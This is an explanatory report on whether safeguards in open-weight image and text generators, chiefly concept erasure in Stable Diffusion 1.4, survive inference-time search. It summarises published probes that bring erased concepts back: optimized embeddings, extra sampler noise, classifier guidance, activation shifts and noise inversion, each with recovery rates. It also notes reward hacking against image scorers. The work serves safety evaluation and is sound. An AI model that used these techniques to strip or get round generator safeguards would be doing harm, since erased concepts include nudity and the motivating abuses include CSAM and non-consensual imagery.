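# Whether safeguards in open-weight image and text generators survive optimization at the time of use

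## Open-weight generators and where their safeguards sit

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts until the model's outputs resemble its examples, and anyone who has them has the working model. The Stable Diffusion and FLUX families of image generators include open-weight releases, and well-known open-weight language models include Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that the developers of most such models publish the weights but not the training code and data, so these models are not strictly "open source", though people often call them that.

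Developers usually try to make a model safe before publishing its weights, to prevent harmful uses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Generators trained on pictures of nudity are also well suited to making non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of a person made or shared without consent. With language models, the concern is more often dangerous knowledge, for instance about pathogens. Safeguards against these uses are applied at different points between the training data and the finished output, and where they are applied largely determines whether they still work after the weights are published.

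### How a diffusion model makes an image

Most current image generators are diffusion models. Maleki and Pourmoazemi (2025), in *Diffusion Models*, put the idea in four words: "noise in, data out". During training, the developer takes a real picture, mixes random noise into it and has a neural network predict the noise. The noisy picture at step $t$ is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

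where $x_0$ is the clean picture, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks from nearly one to nearly zero as $t$ grows. At the far end almost nothing of the picture remains. A network that can predict $\epsilon$ at every level of noise can also help to run the process backwards.

That backward run is called sampling, and it is how a trained generator produces one output. It begins with a block of random numbers, the starting noise, which a seed usually determines. At each step the network estimates the noise in the current block, and the sampler, a program wrapped around the network, removes some of that noise. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes this as coarse-to-fine refinement. In a picture of a church, the overall shape of the building appears before the fine details of its windows.

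Many models run this process on a latent, a compressed numerical form of the image, because its smaller size means each step takes less computation. A decoder then expands the finished latent into pixels. Stable Diffusion works this way. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use flow matching, a close relative of diffusion that connects picture and noise by a straight line and trains the network to predict the direction of travel along it. In both designs, according to *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026), one can estimate the finished latent at any intermediate step from the network's current prediction. Software can therefore check a rough version of the picture well before sampling ends.

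The prompt enters as an embedding, the list of numbers that stands for a word or prompt inside a model. A text encoder turns "a church by a lake" into such a list, and the denoising network receives it at every step. On top of this comes guidance, which nudges each step of sampling toward or away from a property. In its commonest form the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

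$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{without}} + \lambda\,(\epsilon_{\text{with}} - \epsilon_{\text{without}}).$$

A larger $\lambda$ ties the image more closely to the prompt. The same formula can also steer the image away from unwanted content. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, describe the common practice of putting a negative prompt in the "without" slot. If the negative prompt is "airplane", each step moves the image away from airplanes.

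Once the random numbers are drawn, the network's calculations are deterministic, so there is a fixed mapping from noise to image, as Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) observe in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*. *MIRA* (2025) shows that tiny changes to the starting noise can produce markedly different images under the same prompt. A prompt therefore yields a range of images, one for each starting noise, and a test that uses a single seed examines only one of them.

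### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the prompt into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and passes the embeddings through a stack of layers. The numbers passed between layers are the model's internal states. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "the airplane landed on the", for example, "runway" should get a high probability and "church" a low one. The software picks one token, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this for each token of the answer.

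A text generator introduces randomness each time it picks a token, so it has no starting noise. It refuses by producing an ordinary sequence of tokens that training has made likely after certain kinds of request, not through a separate mechanism.

### The safeguards, from training data to output

The earliest place to intervene is the training data. A generator trained without pictures of churches has little to draw one from. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) rate filtering hazardous training data as one of the most durable defenses now available, because nobody can reactivate a capability the model never learned. Filtering does not protect against material that a user supplies at the time of use.

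Developers can also change a model after its main training. For image generators, the usual technique is concept erasure, which edits the model so that it no longer produces a chosen concept. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) explains that erasure methods typically either increase the model's error on the concept or remap it to a harmless substitute, while a second term in the objective preserves everything else. For example, a developer might remap "church" to a plain building. Language models instead get refusal training, in which people rate the model's answers and further training favours the answers they rate well, including refusals of harmful requests. Developers often add adversarial training, in which they write attacks themselves and train the model to withstand them. Filtered data, erasure and refusal training are all weight-level safeguards, which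 are protections built into the model's parameters by training or editing.

The other protections sit outside the weights. A safety classifier is a separate model that scores a prompt or output as safe or unsafe. A prompt filter uses one to check the prompt before it reaches the generator, and an output filter uses one to check the finished image or text before the user receives it. Safety guidance steers each sampling step away from unwanted content. Classifiers make mistakes, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls content filters very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though it notes that some attacks get past them.

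Filters work only if somebody runs them. A person who holds the weights also controls the program around them and can remove the filters without making the generator work any worse. Casper and colleagues call such external tools trivial to disable, and therefore leave them out of their list of safeguards with distinct value for open-weight models. Guidance is also this kind of tool, although writers tend to discuss it separately. Lai and colleagues describe it as a term added during sampling, with no retraining, so a user can remove it by changing the sampler.

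| Safeguard | Position | In the weights? | Can a holder of the weights switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Before training | Yes, as an absence | No |
| Concept erasure or refusal training | After main training, before release | Yes | No, but tampering or search may defeat it |
| Prompt filter | Before the generator receives the prompt | No | Yes |
| Safety guidance | At each step of sampling | No | Yes |
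| Output filter | After the image or text is complete | No | Yes |

Removable safeguards are still worth shipping. Tse and colleagues argue that filters released alongside the weights prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated users and give other developers a starting point for their own safety systems. That seems right, since most people who download a model don't want to remove its safeguards. But against a determined user, only the safeguards in the first two rows of the table remain.

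### Differentiable scores and inference-time optimization

The determined user's main tool is the scoring model, which researchers developed to improve generated images. Image generators often get details wrong, such as putting a colour on the wrong object or garbling the lettering on a sign, so researchers trained models on human preferences to score the images. A scoring model takes a prompt and an image and returns one number, which is higher when people would probably like the image better or find it closer to the prompt.

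Most of these scores are differentiable, which means they change smoothly with the input. One can therefore compute whether a small change to each number in the input would raise or lower the score, and by how much. A person can use this information to improve the score step by step without guessing.

In *ReNO*, Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024) adjusted the starting noise behind an image of a car to raise a score for how much of one chosen colour the picture contained. The car changed colour first, then the background began to change too, while the prompt and the weights stayed the same. When they used preference scores instead, the same approach raised results on two prompt-fidelity benchmarks by over 20 percent in some cases, and people in user studies preferred the images nearly twice as often as those from the popular SDXL model. Each image took 20 to 50 seconds, while earlier methods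 had needed ten minutes or more.

Inference-time optimization means adjusting inputs, noise or internal states during use to reach a goal, without changing the weights. It grew partly out of work on language models. *Adaptive Inference-Time Scaling via Early-Step Latent Verification for Image Editing* (2026) traces the idea to work that improved chatbots' answers by using more computation to search among candidates, an approach researchers then applied to finding better starting noise. Ma and colleagues found that adding denoising steps soon stops helping, whereas searching over noise continues to improve the images. On a standard image benchmark, following the exact gradient took more computation and gave no significant advantage over trying nearby candidates and keeping the best. Lacking gradients is therefore not much of a barrier to this kind of search, although having them helps.

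The method is now routine and takes little compute. *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers* (Bucciarelli, Turri and colleagues, 2026) describes a scorer that uses a generator's internal states, without decoding the picture, and cuts the combined time for generating and checking by 63 percent.

If a search optimizes a score hard enough, it can also find images that score well but aren't what people want, because the score only approximates their preferences. Researchers call this reward hacking. *MIRA* reports high-contrast, oversaturated or unnatural pictures that score well, and Ma and colleagues saw variety collapse as the search converged on the scorer's biases. Starting from Stable Diffusion 3, Zhang and colleagues' method raised the preference score it was optimizing from 29.7 to 43.8, while picking the best of ten images reached 32.1. On a different preference score, which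 neither method was optimizing, the two were nearly equal, at 1.29 and 1.27, so much of the extra gain was evidently specific to the scorer.

The procedure works the same way whether the score rewards beauty or the presence of a particular object. It can therefore be used to test erased models, but if a search ends with an image that a classifier labels "church", an evaluator still has to establish that the image shows a church and that the search has not merely found a weakness in the classifier.

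### What a user can vary, and how fine-tuning differs

Zhang and colleagues sort existing methods by the part of the process they adjust, and the same sorting is useful for safety tests.

The prompt is the most familiar of these, and usually the only one an ordinary user changes. It is made of discrete words, with nothing halfway between "church" and "chapel", so gradients are less directly useful and a search has to move from one wording to another.

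The embedding, one stage further in, consists of continuous numbers, so it can be adjusted in small steps and can take values that no actual sentence would produce. *Diffusion Adaptive Text Embedding for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) refines the embedding during sampling so that the image matches the prompt better.

A user can change the starting noise by drawing another seed, as people do every day when they dislike a picture, or by optimizing the noise toward a score. Only the second is a deliberate search, so a safeguard that fails under a new seed has failed in normal use.

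Internal states are the intermediate values of a model's computation. These are the partly denoised latents and the network's predictions in an image generator, and the values passed between layers in a language model. Zhang and colleagues improve image quality by adjusting the predictions, then pulling them back toward what the model would have produced so that the picture stays natural. Changing internal states can also be tampering, which means changing a model's weights or internal representations in a way that weakens its safeguards. Tse and colleagues therefore count changes to internal activations as tampering even when the weights stay the same.

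Fine-tuning is further training on new examples, and it changes the model's weights. The change persists across all later prompts and can be shared, so one person with the necessary skill can strip a model's safeguards and upload the result for people who lack that skill. Changing a prompt, an embedding, the noise or the internal states affects only the current output and leaves the downloaded file as the developer published it. Fine-tuning also takes more work, because it requires training data and a training run. Defenders need to test against the two separately, since a developer may make an erased concept hard to retrain into a model without learning whether some unusual input already brings it out. Casper and colleagues doubt that any weight-level safeguard can withstand unlimited fine-tuning, and think the realistic aim is to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently burdensome.

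### Hosted access and open weights

With a hosted model, the weights stay on the provider's computers and users send requests through a website or a programming interface. The provider decides what users can vary, generally the prompt and perhaps a few settings. It can keep records, notice someone who submits hundreds of variations on a blocked request, and close the account. It can also layer safeguards so that when one fails, another may still catch the problem. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes this as defence-in-depth. For example, a hosted image service can tolerate imperfect erasure because it also has an output filter.

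The developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor its use centrally, and a search run on a private computer leaves no record with anyone else. A corrected version protects only those who choose to install it. On recall, Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found the update excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Hosting platforms can take a model down, which deters casual users, but copies remain on private machines and other sites. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a matter of shared international interest because the risks spread across borders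 and cannot be undone.

Openness also has large benefits, some of which bear directly on safety. Outside researchers can run the model on their own machines, keep sensitive data there, and adapt the model to languages that large companies neglect. They can also audit it far more thoroughly than a hosted interface permits, because testing a model's response to altered embeddings or internal states requires the weights. Much of what is known about weak safeguards was learned because developers published the models. Weighing these benefits against the risks is a matter for release policy.

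Once the outer layers are gone, a weight-level safeguard has to work on its own. Most developers and researchers first check one with ordinary prompts and a fixed seed, which measures how often it fails in typical use but reveals little about how it holds up against someone who keeps trying. Suppose a model from which churches have been erased still generates one for one seed in a hundred. A test with one seed per prompt would report about 99 percent success, but a person who tried a hundred seeds would have a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one church, even without optimization. Komaei Koma and colleagues use the term "safety illusion" for a model that passes a fixed-seed benchmark but remains unsafe under other, equally ordinary seeds. Someone who can use a score to guide the search depends even less on luck. The question for each safeguard is therefore whether one that works on ordinary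 prompts also works against someone who searches.

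## Tests of whether an erased concept is gone or only avoided

After a developer erases churches from an image generator, the prompt "a church by a lake" still produces a picture, perhaps of a barn or an empty shoreline. Most evaluations count that as a success. But an unedited generator also produces a coherent picture from a meaningless string of letters, so the barn shows only that this prompt no longer leads to a church. The model may still be able to draw one. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of probes, which test whether a model can still produce an erased concept.

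### Avoidance and destruction

Lu and colleagues describe two ways erasure might work. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit redirects the signal that links the prompt to the picture but leaves the model's knowledge of churches largely in place. In destruction-based removal, the edit makes churches improbable whatever the prompt, perhaps to the point that the model never draws one.

Bayes' rule makes the difference more exact. For a prompt $c$ and a picture $x$,

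$$p(x \mid c) \propto p(x)\,p(c \mid x).$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability that the model would produce the picture $x$ without a prompt, and $p(c \mid x)$ measures how well the picture fits the prompt $c$. Guidance works on the second factor, since the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt points toward pictures that fit the prompt better. Avoidance disrupts $p(c \mid x)$, so the word "church" no longer steers the model toward pictures of churches. Destruction lowers $p(x)$ for every picture with a church in it, which Lu and colleagues call reducing the concept's unconditional likelihood.

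If $p(x)$ is intact, any other cue that pulls the model toward churches, such as an odd embedding or a half-finished picture, should bring them back. If $p(x)$ has collapsed, such cues should mostly fail.

### Seven edits of one model

Lu and colleagues applied seven edits to Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022. The edits differ in which weights they change and how they set the new values.

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt's embedding influences the picture. It computes their new weights with a formula that replaces the target concept and preserves other concepts. RECE applies a formula repeatedly, each time finding embeddings that would still produce the concept and removing those too.

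Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) retrains the model so that the prompt "church" steers it away from churches. One version, ESD-x, retrains only the cross-attention layers, while ESD-u retrains the rest of the network, which is less closely tied to the prompt.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. The developer shows the model pictures of churches and adjusts its weights to increase its error on them. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to draw churches more readily, records how the copy's weights moved, and moves the original model's weights in the opposite direction. STEREO first searches for adversarial prompts that bring the concept back, then fine-tunes the model to withstand them.

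The test covered 13 concepts. Ten were objects, including a church, an airliner, a golf ball and a French horn, and three were the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. The team used a separate image classifier to check whether an erased object was visible, and assessed styles with a score of how closely a picture matches a written description. To measure side effects, each time they erased a concept they generated ten pictures of each of the other 12 as controls.

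### What the probes brought back

The oldest kind of probe searches over the text input, either by adjusting the embedding or by looking for actual wordings. Probes that use visual context leave the prompt alone and give the model part of a picture. The model either fills in a masked area of an image that shows the concept or completes a picture that the original, unedited model has begun. Altered-trajectory probes add extra randomness during sampling, so that the picture can move further from the path set by the edit. The table below gives published results for these probes, as the percentage of pictures in which the classifier recognized the erased object. The last column gives the percentage for concepts that were not erased, so higher numbers are better there.

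| Method | Ordinary prompts | Optimized embeddings | Searched wordings | Picture begun by the original model | Extra randomness | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 42.7 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 37.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 36.5 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 32.5 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| Task vectors | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 2.4 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
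| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

With ordinary prompts, all seven methods look successful, which gives a developer little reason to prefer one to another. Optimized embeddings reveal sharp differences between them. UCE rises from 4.4 to 71.2 percent, not far below the unedited model's 78 percent on the same concepts, while STEREO rises from 0.0 to 6.3 percent. Other work finds the same weakness outside the prompt. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) reports that concepts often return through learned embeddings and latents, and *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, 2025) reports that many different starting points still lead to an erased concept.

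The rates for extra randomness are lower but in one respect more worrying, because this probe uses the original prompt and no gradient-based search. With a standard sampler that adds no fresh noise after the start, the edited models almost never produced the erased concept, churches. With a common sampler that adds some noise at each step, the classifier recognized the concept in about 17 percent of pictures from the UCE model and 20 percent from the ESD-x model. Adding more noise than usual raised these rates to about 22 and 31 percent. A user might well change samplers for reasons unrelated to the erased concept, so part of this failure can occur in normal use.

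The figures for extra randomness somewhat overstate how well the probe works. Lu and colleagues ran it several times per prompt and kept the picture that best matched the concept, which raises the success rate even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed. But selection cannot add a church to a finished picture, so the results still support the conclusion on the project page for the published version, where Lu and colleagues write that models edited with UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u seem to still encode the concept and only weakly steer away from it.

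The results from filling in masked pictures are harder to interpret. All seven edited models scored between 62 and 69 percent, against 78 percent for the unedited one, but the classifier was applied to the whole picture, including the real surroundings of the mask. It could have recognized a golf ball from the part left unmasked. The similarity score for the masked area alone is more informative, and it was lowest for STEREO. The task-vector model resisted optimized embeddings but still filled in a recognizable *Starry Night*.

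### The classifier-guidance probe

The published version of the study, presented at NeurIPS 2025, adds a probe that was not in the preprint. The probe uses a small classifier trained to recognize the concept in the noisy latents partway through sampling. Because the classifier is differentiable, the sampler can use its score to move the latent slightly toward the concept at each step, the same mechanism that safety guidance uses to move it away.

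Lu and colleagues report that this probe brought back traces of concepts in models that had withstood other probes, and made the recovered pictures clearer. A third-party summary of the published paper, Paper Notes' *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, gives recognition rates of 47.8 percent for ESD-x, 45.6 for UCE, 33.3 for RECE, 30.2 for task vectors, 5.8 for STEREO and 3.7 for gradient ascent. These numbers are second-hand, though the summary's figures for the earlier probes match the preprint.

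With the task-vector method, steering the latents brought the erased concept back about five times as often as optimizing the embedding did. On the text-based probes alone, the method had looked nearly as robust as STEREO, and an evaluator could reasonably have concluded that it destroyed the concept.

### Why a method passes one probe and fails another

Each probe enters the model at a different place, and most of the edits protect only some of those places. UCE and RECE change how the prompt affects the image. A partly formed image already contains much of what the prompt would have supplied, such as the coarse shape of a church, so the network only has to sharpen it. RECE cut recovery through prompts found by search to 7.2 percent, about a quarter of UCE's rate, but it was only slightly better than UCE when it took over an image that the original model had begun.

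STEREO has a milder form of the same problem. It was trained against adversarial prompts and resists them very well. When it took over a picture from the original model at an early stage, the classifier recognized the concept in 3.2 percent of the results. When it took over somewhat later, the rate was 21.2 percent. For gradient ascent, which is not built around any particular prompt, the rate rose only from 1.1 to 3.2 percent.

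Results for individual concepts can also differ from the average. Lu and colleagues show cases, one of them a church, in which both kinds of text search failed to recover the erased concept but extra randomness succeeded. Optimized embeddings were the strongest probe overall, but a developer who ran only that probe would have missed these cases.

The images a model produces in place of an erased concept offer some independent evidence of whether the concept was destroyed or only avoided. If it was destroyed, the word "church" should still steer the model toward churches, but because churches are now improbable, the model should produce something similar instead, and do so fairly consistently. If the concept is only avoided, the word no longer steers the model correctly, and the replacements should vary. Lu and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they tracked the images as each edit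 grew stronger. Gradient ascent and task vectors tended to converge on one substitute, while the two versions of ESD produced various unrelated images. The team acknowledges that avoidance can sometimes produce a consistent substitute too, so this test can mislead when used alone.

Overall, they judge that most existing methods avoid concepts rather than destroy them. The evidence for this is strong for UCE and ESD, and a different kind of test supports it. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) lightly retrained edited models and found that erased concepts often returned in convincing detail. Retraining changes the weights, so this is tampering rather than inference-time search, but a concept that returns after so little retraining was probably still mostly present in the edited model. The distinction fits task vectors and STEREO less well. They appear to destroy concepts under some probes and only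 avoid them under others, so it may be better to treat destruction and avoidance as ends of a scale.

### The price of thorough erasure

Developers don't simply choose the most resistant method, mainly because of the damage to unrelated concepts shown in the last column of the table. UCE keeps 75.0 percent accuracy on those concepts, close to the unedited model's 78 percent. Accuracy falls to 52.8 percent with STEREO and 52.2 percent with gradient ascent, a loss of about a third. In Lu and colleagues' examples, erasing Van Gogh with STEREO or gradient ascent also visibly spoils pictures of churches and pictures in the style of Picasso.

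A likely explanation is that concepts share parts. A church has a roof, stone walls and arched windows, and so do many other buildings. An edit that changes only the link between the word and the picture can leave these shared features intact. An edit that makes churches improbable has to change the model's estimate of which pictures are plausible, which is hard to do without also affecting similar buildings, such as town halls.

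Some of the apparent robustness may come from general damage to the model. A model that has become worse at drawing in general will also be worse at drawing churches under a probe, even if it has lost nothing specific to churches. General damage can't fully explain the result for gradient ascent, which still drew about half of the unrelated concepts recognizably but almost none of the erased ones. Still, a developer should read the two columns together, because a low recovery rate from a badly degraded model is weak evidence of robustness.

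It is also not always clear what a perfect edit would do. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also remove the related style of Edvard Munch. Someone protecting a painter's estate would probably want Munch left alone, while someone trying to prevent a dangerous kind of image might prefer the edit to affect related concepts too. Whether a change in related concepts counts as a side effect therefore depends on the purpose of the erasure. Current methods do not give developers that much control over these changes anyway.

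Later defense papers describe the same tension. *CGCE* (2025) reports that robust erasure often lowers the quality of safe, unrelated images. Its method leaves the weights unchanged and uses a classifier to detect and rewrite unsafe embeddings before they reach the generator. That may suit a hosted service, but anyone running an open-weight release could remove the classifier. In *SDErasure*, Miao, Fang and colleagues attribute the damage partly to the habit of using one strategy to erase very different concepts.

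The trade-off also appears in newer designs. *Obliviate* (2026) erases concepts from autoregressive image generators, which build a picture piece by piece, much as a language model writes text. Pushing the model harder away from a concept generally improved erasure but reduced image quality. On a model called Liquid, a moderate push gave strong erasure with quality close to the original, whereas on EMU3-GEN further gains in erasure markedly reduced quality.

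The results on Stable Diffusion 1.4 also suggest that greater resistance to recovery doesn't come with a fixed loss on unrelated concepts. ESD-u allowed less than half as much recovery through optimized embeddings as UCE did, and scored less than five points lower on unrelated concepts. STEREO scored almost 18 points lower than ESD-u on those concepts. Seven methods on one model are too few to establish the limit of this trade-off, and a better method could shift it.

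### An audit that borrows from the original model

Several of these probes themselves supply information about the erased concept. The unfinished picture comes from a model that can still generate a church, and the guiding classifier was trained to recognize one. An optimized embedding is fitted to example pictures, so, as Paper Notes observes, the search itself might supply some of what it recovers. Comparing erasure methods reduces this worry. The same kind of search restored 71.2 percent of concepts under UCE and 0.6 percent under gradient ascent, a gap that should have been much smaller if the embedding alone supplied the concept.

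The problem is sharper in an audit that intervenes directly on the model's internal states. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express a model's internal states as a combination of a few active features from a large collection. Some features respond mostly to one thing, such as cats. The team compared the original and edited models on pairs of prompts that differed only in the concept, such as a cat or a dog in the same scene, to find features that responded less to the concept after erasure. During sampling, they then shifted the edited model's internal states in a fixed direction derived from the original model's responses, without changing the weights, prompts or starting noise.

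The audit covered six erasure methods, including UCE and both versions of ESD, and 13 concepts: four objects, four painting styles, four copyrighted characters or logos, and nudity. That makes 78 pairs of concept and method. Before intervening, Shi and colleagues checked for each prompt and seed that the original model drew the concept and the edited model did not. About a fifth of all candidate cases failed this check because the edited model still drew the concept. Eleven pairs had too few usable cases left to test. In each of them, the edited model had drawn the concept in at least 81 of 200 cases, so the untested pairs included some of the least effective erasures.

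For the remaining 67 pairs, the team also applied a shift of the same strength to randomly chosen features, to check whether any disturbance of the internal states would weaken the edit. They counted a concept as recovered only if the targeted shift beat the random one in a paired statistical test and its detection rate was at least 20 percentage points higher. By that standard they recovered 40 pairs, including 26 of 28 for objects and nudity together and 9 of 20 for copyrighted material. Cats erased with UCE, for example, reappeared in 76 percent of test pictures with the targeted shift and in none with the random one.

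Styles mostly did not return. Only 5 of 19 pairs met the standard, and all five involved Georges Seurat, who painted in small dots. When the team rechecked two of these, the detector's verdict depended on whether "pointillism" was available as a rival label, so it may have been responding to dots in general. Shifting the whole internal state instead of a few features brought back the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner, which shows that a failed recovery rules out only the intervention that was tried.

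Success is ambiguous as well, because the shift carries information from the original model. Shi and colleagues found that the shift could produce the concept even when the prompt did not mention it. The edited model may have kept its knowledge of cats and only needed a stronger signal to use it, the shift may have bypassed the edited part of the network, or the model may have assembled a cat largely from what the shift supplied. The audit cannot distinguish between these explanations and leaves open how much of the concept survived erasure. The extra-randomness probe gives clearer evidence that knowledge remained, though it recovers less.

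The practical threat is also narrower than the recovery rates suggest, because deriving the shift requires the original model, and anyone who has the original has little reason to use the edited one. Stable Diffusion 1.4, for example, is freely available. The audit is therefore more useful to developers, who have both versions and can use it to check whether the concept is still recoverable after an edit. It is less informative about releases in which only the edited weights are public.

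The headline count of 40 pairs also reflects some favourable choices. Shi and colleagues tried two ways of choosing where in the network to intervene, which recovered 22 and 37 pairs, and they counted a pair if either way worked. They made some design decisions after seeing test results, and describe this part of the work as exploratory. The detector also accepted some flawed images, including some with cat fur but no cat and others in which repeated bicycle frames crowded out the person the prompt had asked for. Three human raters, given a sample of images from the model with cats erased, judged that 10 of 20 made with the targeted shift showed both a cat and the requested scene, compared with 1 of 20 made with the random shift.

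When the team fixed the intervention in advance and generated new scenes, the effect for cats under UCE shrank to 7 detections in 48 images, against none for the control. This difference falls short of the team's own 20-point standard. In their one trial on a more recent generator, FLUX.1-schnell, the effect was weaker still, with a springer spaniel reappearing in 11 of 48 images with the targeted shift and 8 of 48 with the random one. The rest of the audit and the probes by Lu and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4. There is therefore good evidence that erasure usually means avoidance in that small 2022 model, but the question is much less settled for the larger generators that developers release now.

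## Erased concepts that return with different starting noise

The starting noise changes whenever a user asks for another picture, and two research teams have tested whether it can bring back erased concepts. Rusanovsky and four co-authors took finished pictures of erased concepts and worked back to noise from which an edited model would redraw them, a method that can show such noise exists. Komaei Koma and colleagues drew new noise at random and counted how often the concept came back, which shows how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

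### Recovering the noise behind a picture

If the sampler adds no randomness after the start, one can try to run it in reverse, from picture to noise, which researchers call inversion. Image-editing programs use inversion to find noise that reproduces a photograph, so that a user can change one detail of the scene by altering the prompt. *There and Back Again* (Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja, 2024) explains that inversion adds the noise the network predicts, whereas sampling subtracts it.

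Rusanovsky's team used inversion to test a definition of successful erasure, under which an edited model should have no likely starting noise that produces a good picture of the erased concept. Likelihood matters because an erased concept, such as a church, that appears only from noise no random draw would produce is not much of a failure in ordinary use. Lu and colleagues' definition of destruction likewise depends on the concept becoming improbable.

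The test needs the edited weights, a set of captioned pictures that show the concept, and a reference set of everyday photographs that do not. For each picture the team recovered a starting noise, ran the edited model forward from it and compared the result with the original. They then computed how likely the noise would be as a random draw. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 the starting noise is a block of $k = 16{,}384$ numbers, each from a standard bell curve, so the negative log-likelihood of a block $z$ is

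$$\mathrm{NLL}(z) = \frac{k}{2}\log(2\pi) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_i^2 .$$

A lower value means a higher likelihood. The value depends only on the overall size of the numbers, and for random noise it nearly always falls close to 23,200. A block of zeros has the lowest value of all, yet it makes a poor picture, because the network practically never met such a block in training. The team therefore did not treat lower as better. They measured how far the values for pictures of the erased concept, $E$, lay from those of true random noise, $\mathcal N$, and divided by the same distance for the reference photographs, $R$:

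$$d(E,R) = \frac{\mathrm{EMD}(E,\mathcal N)}{\mathrm{EMD}(R,\mathcal N)} .$$

Earth mover's distance (EMD) measures how far one histogram would have to be shifted to turn it into another. A relative distance of 1 means that the noise behind pictures of the erased concept is no less likely than the noise behind ordinary pictures. A high value would mean that the edit had moved the concept to unlikely noise without affecting anything else. The team's illustration of a good erasure scores about 43.

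Rusanovsky's team tested nine erasure methods on six concepts, though not in every combination, for a total of 42 edited models. All 42 closely reproduced the pictures from the recovered noise. The best relative distance was 2.49, for parachutes erased with ESD. The same result is listed as 2.43 in the team's supplementary tables, which also include the unedited model.

| Concept | Relative distance, unedited model | Relative distance, edited models | Redrawn pictures in which a detector found the concept, edited models |
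|---|---|---|---|
| Parachute | 2.17 | 1.77 to 2.43 | 94 to 98% |
| Church | 2.06 | 1.78 to 2.17 | 96% |
| Garbage truck | 1.98 | 1.05 to 1.94 | 80 to 86% |
| Van Gogh's style | 1.76 | 1.18 to 1.77 | 88% |
| Nudity | 1.37 | 0.54 to 1.45 | 100% |
| Tench (a fish) | 0.52 | 0.42 to 1.03 | 76 to 78% |

The best result looks even weaker when compared with the unedited model, where parachutes already scored 2.17, so ESD added very little. In 33 of the 42 edited models, the relative distance was no higher than in the unedited one. Most of the score seems to reflect the kind of picture rather than the edit. Staniszewski and colleagues found that inversion is least accurate in smooth areas such as a plain sky, which may partly explain why parachutes score high with any model.

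### What a recovered starting point proves

These results are good evidence that suitable starting points still exist and that the edits hardly changed how likely they are. They are weaker evidence that the edited models retain knowledge of churches. *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that unconstrained inversion can rebuild a target picture even on an untrained model, so a successful reconstruction doesn't by itself prove that a model knows the concept.

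The recovered noise also retains part of the picture. Staniszewski and colleagues compared recovered noise with truly random noise in several diffusion models and found that neighbouring values were much more strongly correlated in the recovered noise. In some cases, the coarse shape of the original object was visible. *M-ErasureBench* likewise describes recovered latents as preserving information about the concept. The likelihood formula above cannot detect such patterns because it adds up the squares of the values regardless of their positions in the block.

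As a control, Rusanovsky's team cut a picture of a church into small squares, shuffled them, and put the scrambled picture through the same procedure on a model edited to erase churches. The reconstruction was poor and the recovered noise was less likely, so the procedure doesn't reproduce everything equally well. But a scrambled picture is unusual input for any image model, edited or not, so the control can't distinguish a model that has lost the concept of a church from one that has kept it.

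The noise behind pictures of an erased concept is also "likely" only relative to the noise behind ordinary photographs. In one of the edited models, the values for random noise averaged about 23,300, with a standard deviation of 91. The average was about 24,900 for noise behind ordinary photographs and about 24,400 for noise behind pictures of the erased concept. Both averages are more than ten standard deviations from a typical draw, so a user who kept generating new pictures would practically never get such noise by chance. That the erased pictures lie no further out than ordinary photographs is informative about the edits, but it doesn't show how often the concept returns in use.

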